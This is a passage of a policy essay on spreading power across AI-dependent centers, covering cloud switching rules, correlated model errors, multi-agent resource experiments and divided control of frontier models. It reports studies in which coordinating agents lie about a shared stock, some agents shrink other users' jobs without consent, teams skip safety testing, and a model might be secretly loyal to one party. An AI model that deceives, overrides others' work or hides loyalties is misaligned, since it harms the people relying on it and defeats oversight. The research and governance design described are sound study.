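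From January 12, 2027, providers also can't charge for the switch itself, including the transfer of data out of their systems. But *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that customers will still have to pay for the work of moving, which may cost far more than the fees. Slashdot's *US Tech Giants Warn Europe* (2026) reports an estimate that another law, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, would cost €115 billion over ten years as governments and companies move their work and rewrite software. A lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta commissioned the estimate, so it may well be too high. Still, if moving costs even a fraction of that, free data transfer won't be enough to make the threat of exit credible.

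It is too early to say whether the Data Act works. The ban on switching charges hasn't begun, and the official review isn't due until 2028, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the best available evidence, a description of the market by the Dutch competition regulator. About a year after the act took effect, the three largest providers served about 75 percent of the market, and the regulator thought that high switching costs, closed systems and complex contracts still discouraged customers from leaving. This suggests that a legal right to leave isn't enough, but it doesn't show what the market would look like without one. Many customers may not know about the right, since the law firm Taylor Wessing described awareness of the rules as limited.

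The act also has gaps that matter for AI. Rijo reports that the Dutch regulator's draft guidance counts someone as a customer only if they use a service specifically to access shared computing capacity. This could exclude people who use an AI agent for its advice. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, services designed for a single customer are exempt from some of the switching duties, so a ministry that orders a custom AI system may have less protection than a shop that rents a standard one. The ministry should write portability into the contract, perhaps starting from the standard clauses in the European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*.

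The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes a plan to exempt small providers from some of the switching rules. This makes some sense, because a small provider usually has more to lose from each customer's departure, but its customers can find it just as hard to leave. Meanwhile, the Commission is investigating the cloud market under a separate competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that the Commission is now examining interoperability, pricing and contract terms, which the ban on switching charges largely doesn't address.

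The 2028 review will be more informative if regulators start collecting figures before the ban begins. Counting the customers who switch isn't enough, since few departures could mean that customers are trapped or that the threat of leaving is working. Regulators should also record what providers offer customers who ask to leave, and how long a typical move takes. A public body can test whether it could leave by moving one office's work to another supplier for a month each year. If the office can't do its job that month, the body's right to leave is of little practical use.

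### Where nobody can leave

Some centers have members who can't go anywhere else. A village can quit the association that manages its river, but it will still depend on the water that villages upstream let past. Quitting may only free an upstream village to take more water, so the threat of exit gives the most power to upstream villages, which need protection least.

An army is an even harder case, because it defends everyone in the country or nobody. Tiebout treated national defense differently from local services because the majority sets one level of spending and expects everybody to pay for it. Someone who fears that her own army will turn on her can only emigrate, and a government that controls the army can close the border. Police forces and courts pose the same problem on a smaller scale, since people can move to another town to escape a bad police chief but can't choose who arrests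 them once they are suspects.

People in these situations need votes, courts and officials who can refuse an order. They may still be able to replace the company that supplies the center's AI. The villages can't leave their river, but they can hire a forecasting company for one season at a time, keep their own copy of every sensor reading, and let any three villages call a vote on replacing the company. A second company could forecast one stretch of the river all year, so that it is ready to take over before the next planting.

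## Making sure that separate centers decide independently

A second forecasting company protects the villages only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. If both companies build on the same AI model, the villages may pay for two forecasts that contain the same error. This is a monoculture, in which many formally separate centers rely on the same or very similar AI models. Each center may still have its own money and the right to refuse, but they all decide the same way.

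### How often five centers fail together

Suppose five villages each have a forecast that fails in 10 percent of seasons. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same season is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the forecasts share every error, the chance is 10 percent.

Suppose half of each village's risk comes from a shared model. The model fails in 5 percent of seasons, and all five forecasts fail with it. In the other 95 percent, each forecast fails independently 5.3 percent of the time, so its overall failure rate is still 10 percent. The chance that all five fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁵, or about 5 percent. That is half the chance with fully shared errors, but 5,000 times the chance with independent ones.

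| Risk that comes from the shared model | Seasons when no forecast fails | Seasons when all five fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.001% |
| Half | 72% | 5% |
| All | 90% | 10% |

Each village's forecast fails at the same rate in every row. A monoculture makes the failures coincide, so more seasons pass without any failure, and it can look safer until a season when many forecasts fail at once. Failing together is better where a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, as with laboratories that keep a dangerous virus, but worse where a village with a good forecast could have warned the others.

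### Where the idea comes from

The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one pest can destroy the harvest of a whole region planted with a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied it to decisions in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They showed that employers who all adopt the same hiring algorithm can end up with worse employees on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's own judgment. If it underrates a good applicant, every employer using it makes the same mistake.

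Other scholars worried that a shared algorithm could shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, answer that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whichever algorithms the employers use. They accept that separate algorithms gather more information, but in their simulations a single algorithm that pooled all the separate judgments did slightly better. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the harm in one model of a hiring market.

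These replies are stronger for hiring than for government. A permit office can approve everyone who meets its standard, so when a shared model wrongly rejects someone, nobody else gets a permit in her place. A pooled algorithm also needs an operator, which brings back a single center that could abuse its power.

### How similar the mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

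Comparing models' shared errors with random guessing is a weak test, because some wrong answers are attractive to every model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this by measuring how often other models chose the same wrong answer. Among 38 models, shared errors were still more common than chance would predict, but the excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing had the least structure in common.

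Whether models all fail on the same question also depends on the question's format. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and every model missed the same 17. A few faulty answer keys could explain some of these. On 79 science questions, at least one model got each question right when the models could choose from a list, but all of them missed the same ten when they had to write their own answers. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make a group of models look more independent than it is.

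*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the most alarming figure, a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. This figure deserves less weight because the models are old by now and the method subtracts the same outcome from each forecast. Two forecasters who always said "50 percent" would therefore have perfectly correlated errors.

Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether they fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested this in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* by changing one agent in a pair that worked on a task together. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the tasks where at least one did. For two independent agents that each fail 10 percent of the time, the figure would be about 5 percent. Using a different model for one agent reduced the overlap, but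 choosing that model from a different company did not reduce it significantly further. Kim and colleagues did find that models from the same company make slightly more similar errors, so changing companies may help a little.

### Two roads and one warning

Centers can also harm one another by reacting alike to accurate information. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 AI agents chose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, so everyone's trip took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 if they all chose the same road.

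All the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each saw its own last five trips and, in three of the four versions, a daily message that went to everyone. Each agent also had instructions to consider how others might react.

| Daily message | What the agents did | Typical trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly all changed roads every day | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | Many moved at once to the faster road | 71 minutes |
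| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | Split fairly evenly | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | About 96 percent stayed on the crowded road | 95 minutes |

The warning prevented the rush it predicted. When 47 agents were on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but they rarely did. Their stated reasons mostly mentioned other drivers switching. The pattern persisted when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

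People did much better than the agents, averaging about 62 minutes per trip in twelve groups of 20, whether they saw the travel times or the tip with the warning. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so the roads stayed balanced. In agent groups of the same size, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip less than a tenth of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the people earned a bonus for short trips and played at a different time.

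The researchers then mixed people and agents in 24 groups of 20 and gave everyone the tip and the warning.

| Agents in the group | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

In the groups with 10 or 15 agents, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents, the group average was 71 minutes, far better than the 96 minutes in groups made up only of agents, but the agents bore nearly all the delay. If the agents had been driving for clients, those clients would have borne it instead.

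The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning also made Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the emptier road more often, but it added only about 3 minutes to Haiku's trips and 5 to Gemini's, and neither model settled permanently on one road. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even with the tip alone and averaged 92 minutes, so a newer model that reasons can still have the problem. Nobody has yet tested whether mixing models on the same roads would solve it.

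Giving the agents different information did shorten trips. In groups of 20, the typical trip took 65 minutes when five agents got the tip with the warning and the other 15 got the travel times, compared with 71 minutes when all 20 got the travel times.

### Spare capacity that nobody used

The same team studied a different kind of waste in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Agents sent jobs to two servers, one of which had recovered from a failure but was still listed as down in a delayed status report. In the final round, nine agents each had one job left. The recovered server could process six jobs and the other two, so eight of the nine agents could finish.

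The researchers showed every agent a record of a job that had just succeeded on the recovered server. Four of the five models then sent nearly every job there, completing about six and leaving the smaller server idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favored the smaller server and completed fewer than five. The record was accurate, and each agent could reasonably act on it, but too many agents did the same thing.

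The researchers then added a random number to the agents' information without explaining what it was for. Either all nine agents in a group got the same number or each got a different one.

| Model | Jobs completed with no number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.0 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
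| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Across all groups, the researchers used the same numbers in both versions, and Sol and Gemini each chose each server about as often in one version as in the other. The improvement therefore came from differences among the agents within a group. When all the agents in a group had the same number, whole groups of Sol agents chose the same server, sometimes the smaller one.

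Luna and Haiku hardly responded to the numbers. Telling each agent which server to use for which numbers raised Haiku's result to about 7.5 jobs but didn't reliably help Luna. A fifth model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused a third of the requests that included a number. Crowding did no harm when fewer jobs remained or the agents had another round to finish them. Similar choices are therefore a problem only if they overload something. They can also help, as in Bali, where farmers protect one another from pests by planting at the same time.

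### Testing for independence

A group of centers, or an auditor working for them, can check how independently they decide.

1. Give every center the same cases, including rare and difficult ones with known outcomes. Each center should use its normal data, instructions and staff, because two different models may still depend on the same faulty gauge. Repeat each case several times, since an AI system can answer differently each time.

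2. Check the grading before comparing the centers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six developers and found an average correlation of 0.43 between which questions they got right. After a provisional regrading it was 0.21.

3. Compare the errors of each pair. If two centers each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, independence predicts about 10 shared errors. In the example where half the risk is shared, there would be about 53, a correlation of 0.47. For *n* centers with an average correlation of *ρ*, a rough measure of how many independent opinions they provide is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). At 0.47, five centers are worth about 1.7. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used this kind of calculation and found that five models provided about 1.6.

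4. Count the cases that every center gets wrong. Pairs can't reveal this number. Three centers that each fail half the time could show no correlation between any two of them and still all fail together in anything from 0 to 25 percent of cases. Even if no case in 300 defeats all five centers, the true rate could be about 1 percent, so a test this size can't confirm a promise of one failure in 100,000.

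5. Remove one supplier in a trial and see which centers can still decide. Then replace its model with another and rerun the same cases. If shared errors fall sharply, the supplier's model was probably causing them.

6. Send every center the same warning or piece of good news, and add up what they do. Each response may look sensible alone while the total overloads a road or empties a reservoir.

If the centers' AI systems read one another's work, the removal test should start the remaining centers from records that the removed supplier never influenced. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) told one agent in a hiring team to favor stereotypical candidates. The other agents picked up its bias and kept it after the researchers removed the first agent. Testers should also repeat the whole test when a supplier updates its model, since an update can suddenly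 make two systems more alike.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | When it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Models have different blind spots | Extra contracts, and perhaps a weaker model |
| Different data | A shared source may be wrong or incomplete | More sensors, surveys and staff |
| Different instructions or random numbers | Too many centers choose the same good option | Little money, but results vary by model |
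| Human review | People notice or know different things | Time, and people can share biases too |

Using different models helps most when they are about equally good. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining models reduced shared failures, but by less than half as much as would be expected if the models were independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the wording of the instructions. But on the harder questions in Chen's study, a majority vote of three models was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted it. Ganesh and colleagues found that agents using different models still converged when they discussed their work, so centers should record their own answers before they see anyone else's.

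Using different data can correct errors that switching models would not reveal. If every village relies on the same broken river gauge, five excellent models will all be wrong. A second gauge may cost less than a second AI contract, and a disagreement between the gauges is a useful warning. Using different data or models doesn't help if everyone pursues the same bad goal. Five different models told to maximize timber might all have recommended planting spruce.

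Different instructions are the cheapest remedy when a good option has limited room. They don't give a model knowledge that it lacks.

Human review is slow if people check everything. At ten minutes a case, 1,000 cases take about 167 hours, while a random sample of 50 takes just over eight. A reviewer should write down her own decision before she sees the AI's, because otherwise she may just approve it. People's judgments aren't fully independent of the models' either. Spiro found that even before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters made their worst errors on roughly the same topics as the models, though the comparison covered only five topics.

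The villages can get most of the protection if one of them uses a different system. If half the risk comes from a shared model, all five forecasts fail together in 5 percent of seasons. If one village switches to an independent forecast that also fails 10 percent of the time, all five fail together in 0.5 percent of seasons. But if the villages decide by majority vote, the other four can outvote that village even when its forecast is right. That village needs the right to publish its forecast and to store its own water when it expects a drought.

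## Setting rules for AI agents that share a resource

AI agents can now order a farmer's water, book her turn on the canal and bargain with her neighbors' agents. Human communities have often looked after a shared resource when their members could talk, make their own rules, watch one another and punish cheats. But the lessons from communities in Alanya and Nepal may not carry over to AI agents, because the agents don't meet socially or have to live beside one another for decades.

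### Simulated fisheries and power grids

Most experiments on this question build on GovSim, a simulation from Piatti, Jin and colleagues' *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In each run, agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and they succeed if they keep harvesting without using up the resource. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the setup as five copies of the same language model. Even the best model of the time sustained the resource in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Talking to one another helped the agents a great deal, as it does people, and so did a sentence stating how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink.

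Newer models can sustain a shared resource without communicating when there is enough for everyone. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents drew on a shared energy reserve that refills itself. Each was instructed to keep its own electricity on, and none could communicate. All three model families preserved the reserve as long as it could refill as fast as they needed energy. When their needs were 20 percent above the fastest possible refill rate, all three drained it, though using less early on would have left them with more later. The researchers calculated that even selfish users could have sustained the reserve if they had cared enough about the future.

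These agents had no way to agree on a rule, so the experiment shows what happens without institutions. It also suggests that a good record in wet years is weak evidence of how a district's agents will behave in a drought.

### One coordinator or many agents

The strongest evidence for putting one agent in charge comes from *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026). *Worse Together* compared a coordinator, one AI agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. It covered 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them.

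| What the users share | Measure of success | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for overnight computing jobs | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Machines that test software before a release | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| A clinic's full calendar, with patients' details scattered over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

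In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honored one user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did.

The computing budget has the widest gap in the table. In one scenario, four researchers want 288 million tokens' worth of AI work from a budget of 100 million. If four jobs needed 50 million tokens each, giving two of them the full amount would finish both, while splitting the budget equally among all four would finish none. Larger teams scored lower mainly where they had used more tokens on work that nobody finished.

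Many agents in large teams did nothing. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 82 percent of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 25 percent did in teams of sixteen. No agent took on the job of deciding whose work mattered most. Instead, GPT agents and those based on Qwen, a Chinese model, shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher, so a district that judged its agents only by the total harvest might reward them for stealing from others.

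At the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but failed to act on it. When Opus 5's team missed a patient whose details came in over several calls, at least one agent had all the details in 80 percent of cases. The agents often booked the patient for a later day because they were reluctant to move a routine appointment. Opus 5's teams did better, at 81 percent against 70, when they couldn't message one another and relied on the calendar and shared patient notes. This differs from GovSim, where talking was very important, and is a reason to give agents a good shared record before giving them a chat channel.

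The personal assistants had a simpler problem. The agent that placed the order was almost always sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the request arrived.

### Rules that closed the gap

The researchers then added rules, and the teams matched or outperformed the coordinator in three of the four settings, while every user kept a separate agent.

For the computing budget, the researchers added a team lead with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. The arrangement worked even when the lead could only give advice. In the software setting, the researchers told every agent the release manager's priority order and had the lead drop the last item. The teams reached 97 percent of the best possible value, and Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead.

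The clinic agents were instructed not to put off an urgent patient, to act on what a relative told them, and to book before the call ended. Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios then rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for its coordinator.

For the personal assistants, a software check stopped an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed attempts with this check, 73 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent on a plain rerun. Letting only one agent place the order barely improved on the plain rerun, at 47 percent, because that didn't address the problem of unread messages.

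These comparisons favor the teams, because the coordinators worked without the extra rules. The researchers also designed each rule after seeing what went wrong, and the best result in the software setting comes from only five runs of each of three scenarios. The results still show that separate agents can fail because they lack a rule, and that putting one agent in charge isn't the only remedy, but they don't show that teams are better than coordinators.

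Rules also make a large difference when agents bargain. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested the same AI buyers and sellers, with the same costs and values, under five sets of market rules. They achieved 89 percent of the possible gains from trade when a central market collected sealed bids and matched them, but only 56 percent when they bargained in random pairs. The central market did better without rules about what agents should want or how much a unit was worth to them.

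### A center that takes for itself

The coordinator in these experiments had nothing to gain by cheating anyone. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, studied centers that did.

Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an ordinary agent can take up to $30. It earns $1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. The remainder then doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains.

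If all four agents take $15, $60 remains, each earns $20 ($5 from what it took and $15 from its share of the remainder), and the pool refills. If all four take $30, each earns only $10 and the pool is gone. But an agent that maximizes only its earnings in the current round does better by taking more, because an extra $3 earns it $1 and reduces its share of the remainder by only $0.75.

Borah ran four versions of this game. In the first, all four agents are equals and choose at the same time. In the second, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but can take no more than $30. In the third, a "king" also chooses last but can take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool, and can lie. The table shows, for six of the eleven models, how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

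| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who reports the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only five runs. For GPT-5, the pool survived all five runs with a boss and none with a king, and a split that clean would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. With a king, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kept the pool alive in every run. But a group with a king depends on one model's restraint, and the next model may behave differently.

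GPT-5's king shared the blame with the other three agents. On average, it took about 37 percent of what the others had left, almost the same as GPT-5's boss. The other agents changed more. They took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in 8 percent of their turns under a boss and in 64 percent under a king. They had little reason to save anything for an agent that could take it all. Across the eleven models, however, the pool collapsed sooner when the leader took a larger share.

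The kings also lied about the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds across the six models that Borah examined. Most understated it, which would lead the others to take less and leave more for the king. The names "king" and "peasant" don't seem to explain the behavior, because the results hardly changed when Borah replaced them with neutral labels for two of the models.

Borah adapted the game from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), an experiment in which 70 groups of four students each played a single round of one of six games. Groups that shared a pool earned about as much with a boss as they did as equals, but much less with a king. The first three players left about $70 in the pool on average, and the king took about $48 of it, $18 more than anyone else was allowed to take. In a follow-up, *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox,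 Ostrom and colleagues, 2012), unequal power did more damage when people took from a common pool than when they paid into one. A powerful official may therefore need tighter limits when dividing water than when collecting fees to repair the canal.

In the experiments with students and with GPT-5, a leader who moved last did little harm under the same limit as everyone else, and a lot of harm without one. Weaker models did badly even with a boss, so a limit isn't always enough. Neither experiment let the other players talk, punish the leader or choose a new one. The game also pays everybody for what stays in the pool, while a farmer earns nothing from water in the reservoir until she can use it.

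### Telling a coordinator from a king

The two lines of research are compatible, though they seem to support opposite conclusions about a single center. The case for a center depends on whose interests it serves, what it may take and who can stop it.

| Center | Whose interests it serves | What it may take | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | All users' | Nothing for itself | Nobody |
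| Lead that only advises | The whole team's | Nothing | Any agent, by ignoring it |
| Boss | Its own | As much as anyone else | Nobody, but it has a limit |
| King | Its own | Everything left | Nobody |

The coordinator did well because the researchers set it up to serve everyone. Farmers can't be so sure of the system they buy. If it is secretly loyal to one large landowner, it can use its power and excellent information for that landowner's benefit. A district can check the limit on what a center may take and the power to stop it more easily than the center's motives, so it should rely mainly on those two safeguards. The results for the lead that only advised are encouraging, because teams gained a lot from its ranking without having to obey it.

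### Letting agents write the rules

Human communities tend to do better when they can make their own rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests whether the same is true of AI agents. Five agents in a GovSim fishery could write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them, and any law that passed took effect automatically. The experiment used eight models, mostly small ones, with five runs each.

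Each of the five agents needs 7 fish per round, or 35 in total. When the lake could supply 50, the chance of lasting all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 percent without laws to 75 percent with them. This result is promising but uncertain, because the difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake could supply only 28 fish, enough for four agents, and self-government raised survival only from 0 to 2.5 percent.

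The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including laws to expel a member, but usually voted them down. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised survival to 15 percent. A reserve of 100 fish raised it to 27.5 percent, and when a group survived, usually all its members did. The shortfall was at most 7 fish per round, or 84 over 12 rounds, so the reserve could have saved everyone every time. Most groups still failed, because the reserve helped only if they passed a law to share it out.

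A harmful rule's chance of passing also depended heavily on whether the ballot showed whom it would hurt. The same expulsion law passed 8 percent of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove at once, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody. The voters understood that the law would remove an agent, since most of them mentioned the removal when explaining their votes.

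### When safety is nobody's job

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when people who would act if alone fail to act in a group because each leaves it to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among AI agents that shared a goal and had no reason to compete.

In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They had to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between saving more lives and staying within budget. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs $108,000 at $4,000 each, which is already $1,080 per patient.

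With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, software from a team of nine agents caught fewer of the cases than software from a single agent, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the two weakest. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A district therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or assume that a better model will solve the problem.

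The teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed sick patients, or fix it once they noticed. These three differences statistically account for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, but less of the gap in the news task. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and a group chat helped only some models. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to give every agent a written statement of what safety required. All the models came from one company, so models from other companies may respond differently.

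### Quotas and records for an irrigation district

In a hypothetical district, 40 equal farms share one canal, and each has an AI agent that orders its water. In a normal week the reservoir supplies 2,000 units, or 50 per farm. In a drought it supplies 1,000. If every agent still orders 50, the first 20 farms along the canal use all the water, leaving none for the other 20.

The district should agree on a drought quota of 25 units per farm before a drought. The simulated agents behaved worst under scarcity, when self-written rules also helped least. The gates should block any order above the quota, including one from the coordinator or the farm nearest the reservoir. This limit has the strongest evidence of any of the district's rules, with support from experiments on both people and AI.

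A reserve makes the cut smaller. Holding back 100 units in each of ten normal weeks leaves each farm with 2.5 fewer units a week, but saves 1,000 units, enough to raise the drought quota from 25 to 30 for five weeks. The release rule should take effect automatically when the reservoir falls below a set level, since most of Rehm's groups failed even with a reserve.

Some farmers will need more water than others. They could trade part of their quotas in a weekly market with sealed bids, which worked better for AI agents than bargaining in pairs. If fruit trees need 15 units a week to survive, the district could ban the sale of a farm's last 15 units so that an agent can't kill the trees by making a bad trade.

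Every agent should be able to read the reservoir gauge, all the orders and all the deliveries without relying on the coordinator, which could otherwise understate the supply as Borah's kings did. An order should count only after the agent has read any new notices, such as a warning that a gate is broken. If an agent doesn't respond, its farm should still receive its normal delivery, because many agents in large teams never act. Nobody has tested such a default, but it would take little effort to adopt.

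### A coordinator with limited powers

The canal can serve only a few farms at once, so someone has to schedule deliveries. A coordinator can do this and match bids in the water market. It should follow written priorities that the farmers have voted on, such as watering young trees first. It shouldn't own land, trade water for itself, change a quota or cancel a farm's order. The farmers should be able to replace it at the end of any month, and should keep a simple fixed rota to use in the meantime.

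The simulations support only part of this. They show that a coordinator can add a lot of value, and that a lead can do so with advice alone in teams of up to eight. Nobody has tested a coordinator with exactly these limits. In teams of sixteen, an added lead still fell short of the coordinator, and a district of 40 farms is much larger than those teams.

One named person should also be responsible for the canal as a whole. Every morning she checks whether water is reaching the last farm and whether the reservoir will last the season. If something is wrong, she can cut every farm's delivery by the same percentage for up to two days. She can't move water from one farm to another, so she can't use an emergency to punish an opponent. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment had much broader authority, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain under these limits.

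### Penalties and appeals

Farmers need some way to punish an agent that cheats, for example one that falsely reports a broken gate to get extra water. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a successor to GovSim in which agents can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another and can vote on a shared norm. In tests with simple software agents that followed fixed rules, cooperation faded after punishment was switched off.

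Agents can also punish a member that broke no rule, so a penalty should require a recorded violation, evidence that everyone can see and an earlier warning. When Rehm told AI agents that expelling a member required all three, in a case that met none of them, approval for the expulsion fell by 28 percentage points. Approval fell by only 10 points when Rehm told them that the expelled agent would die. AI agents may therefore follow a clear procedure more reliably than they avoid harm.

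A farmer who objects to a penalty or a delivery schedule could appeal to three other farmers, chosen by lot, who must answer within a day. Her farm would keep receiving at least 15 units while she waits. None of these experiments tested an appeal to people, so this rule is based on the experience of human communities.

Before the farmers vote on a new rule, they should see which farms it would have hurt last season and in the worst drought on record. Otherwise, they might pass a harmful rule because nobody has felt its effects yet. But knowing who would lose can also make a necessary sacrifice harder to approve, as it did in Rehm's fishery. That is another reason to agree on equal cuts in advance, so that nobody has to vote on cuts to individual farms during a drought.

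### A trial before use

None of the simulations include real farmers, who may go bankrupt, sue the district or break open a gate at night. Most of the experiments also used the same model for every agent in a group, and such agents may all choose the same hour to draw water. The district should therefore test its rules with the agents its farmers use.

It can start by replaying its own records, including the worst drought, with all 40 agents. The replay should compare separate agents under the new rules, a single coordinator under the same rules, and the farmers' usual practice. The single coordinator provides the fair comparison that *Worse Together* lacks. Testers should also make the coordinator send false information about the reservoir, block messages from half the agents, and instruct one agent to take as much water as it can.

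Five successful runs aren't enough, because rules that fail in 45 percent of droughts would still get through five simulated droughts in a row about 5 percent of the time. If the rules get through 60 different simulated droughts without a failure, their true failure rate is probably below 5 percent, at least for droughts like the simulated ones.

The district can then try the rules on one branch of the canal for a season, with people ready to work the gates by hand. Before the trial starts, the farmers should decide what would end it. It would be sensible to stop if any farm gets less than 15 units in a week, or if a farm's order is changed even once without its owner's approval. The farmers should also compare the harvest on the worst-off farm with the total, since a higher total could come from drying out the farms at the end of the canal.

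## Dividing control over the most capable AI systems

The farmers in the irrigation district can replace their coordinator at the end of any month, but they have no say over the company that trained the coordinator's model. If that company secretly trained the model to be loyal to one landowner, a new coordinator built on the same model might have the same loyalty. A frontier AI developer (a company or state project that trains the most capable AI systems) can affect every center that relies on its models, so protecting those centers also requires dividing control of the models.

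### Six powers over one AI system

Control over an AI system includes at least six powers: training its model, holding the model's weights, setting the system's instructions, granting access to it, inspecting it, and stopping it. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run or retrain the model.

A benefits agency might use an AI system to decide 100,000 disability claims a month. The agency's director would write the instructions, and the company that built the system would do nearly everything else.

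| Power | Who holds it at first | Who could hold it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | The company | The company, with a separate team for each stage |
| Hold the weights | The company | A public computing center outside the agency |
| Set the instructions | The director | The director, if a commissioner appointed by parliament approves |
| Grant access | The director | The computing center, from a list the commissioner approves |
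| Inspect | The company | The national auditor and an outside testing firm, separately |
| Stop | The director or the company | The director, the auditor or a court, each acting alone |

Changing the system's instructions should require more than one person's agreement, and any one inspector should be able to raise the alarm. These rules make misuse harder because it requires the approvers to agree and everyone who could expose it to keep quiet. When the system is stopped, new claims should go to human staff and existing payments should continue, so that no one can cut people off by stopping it.

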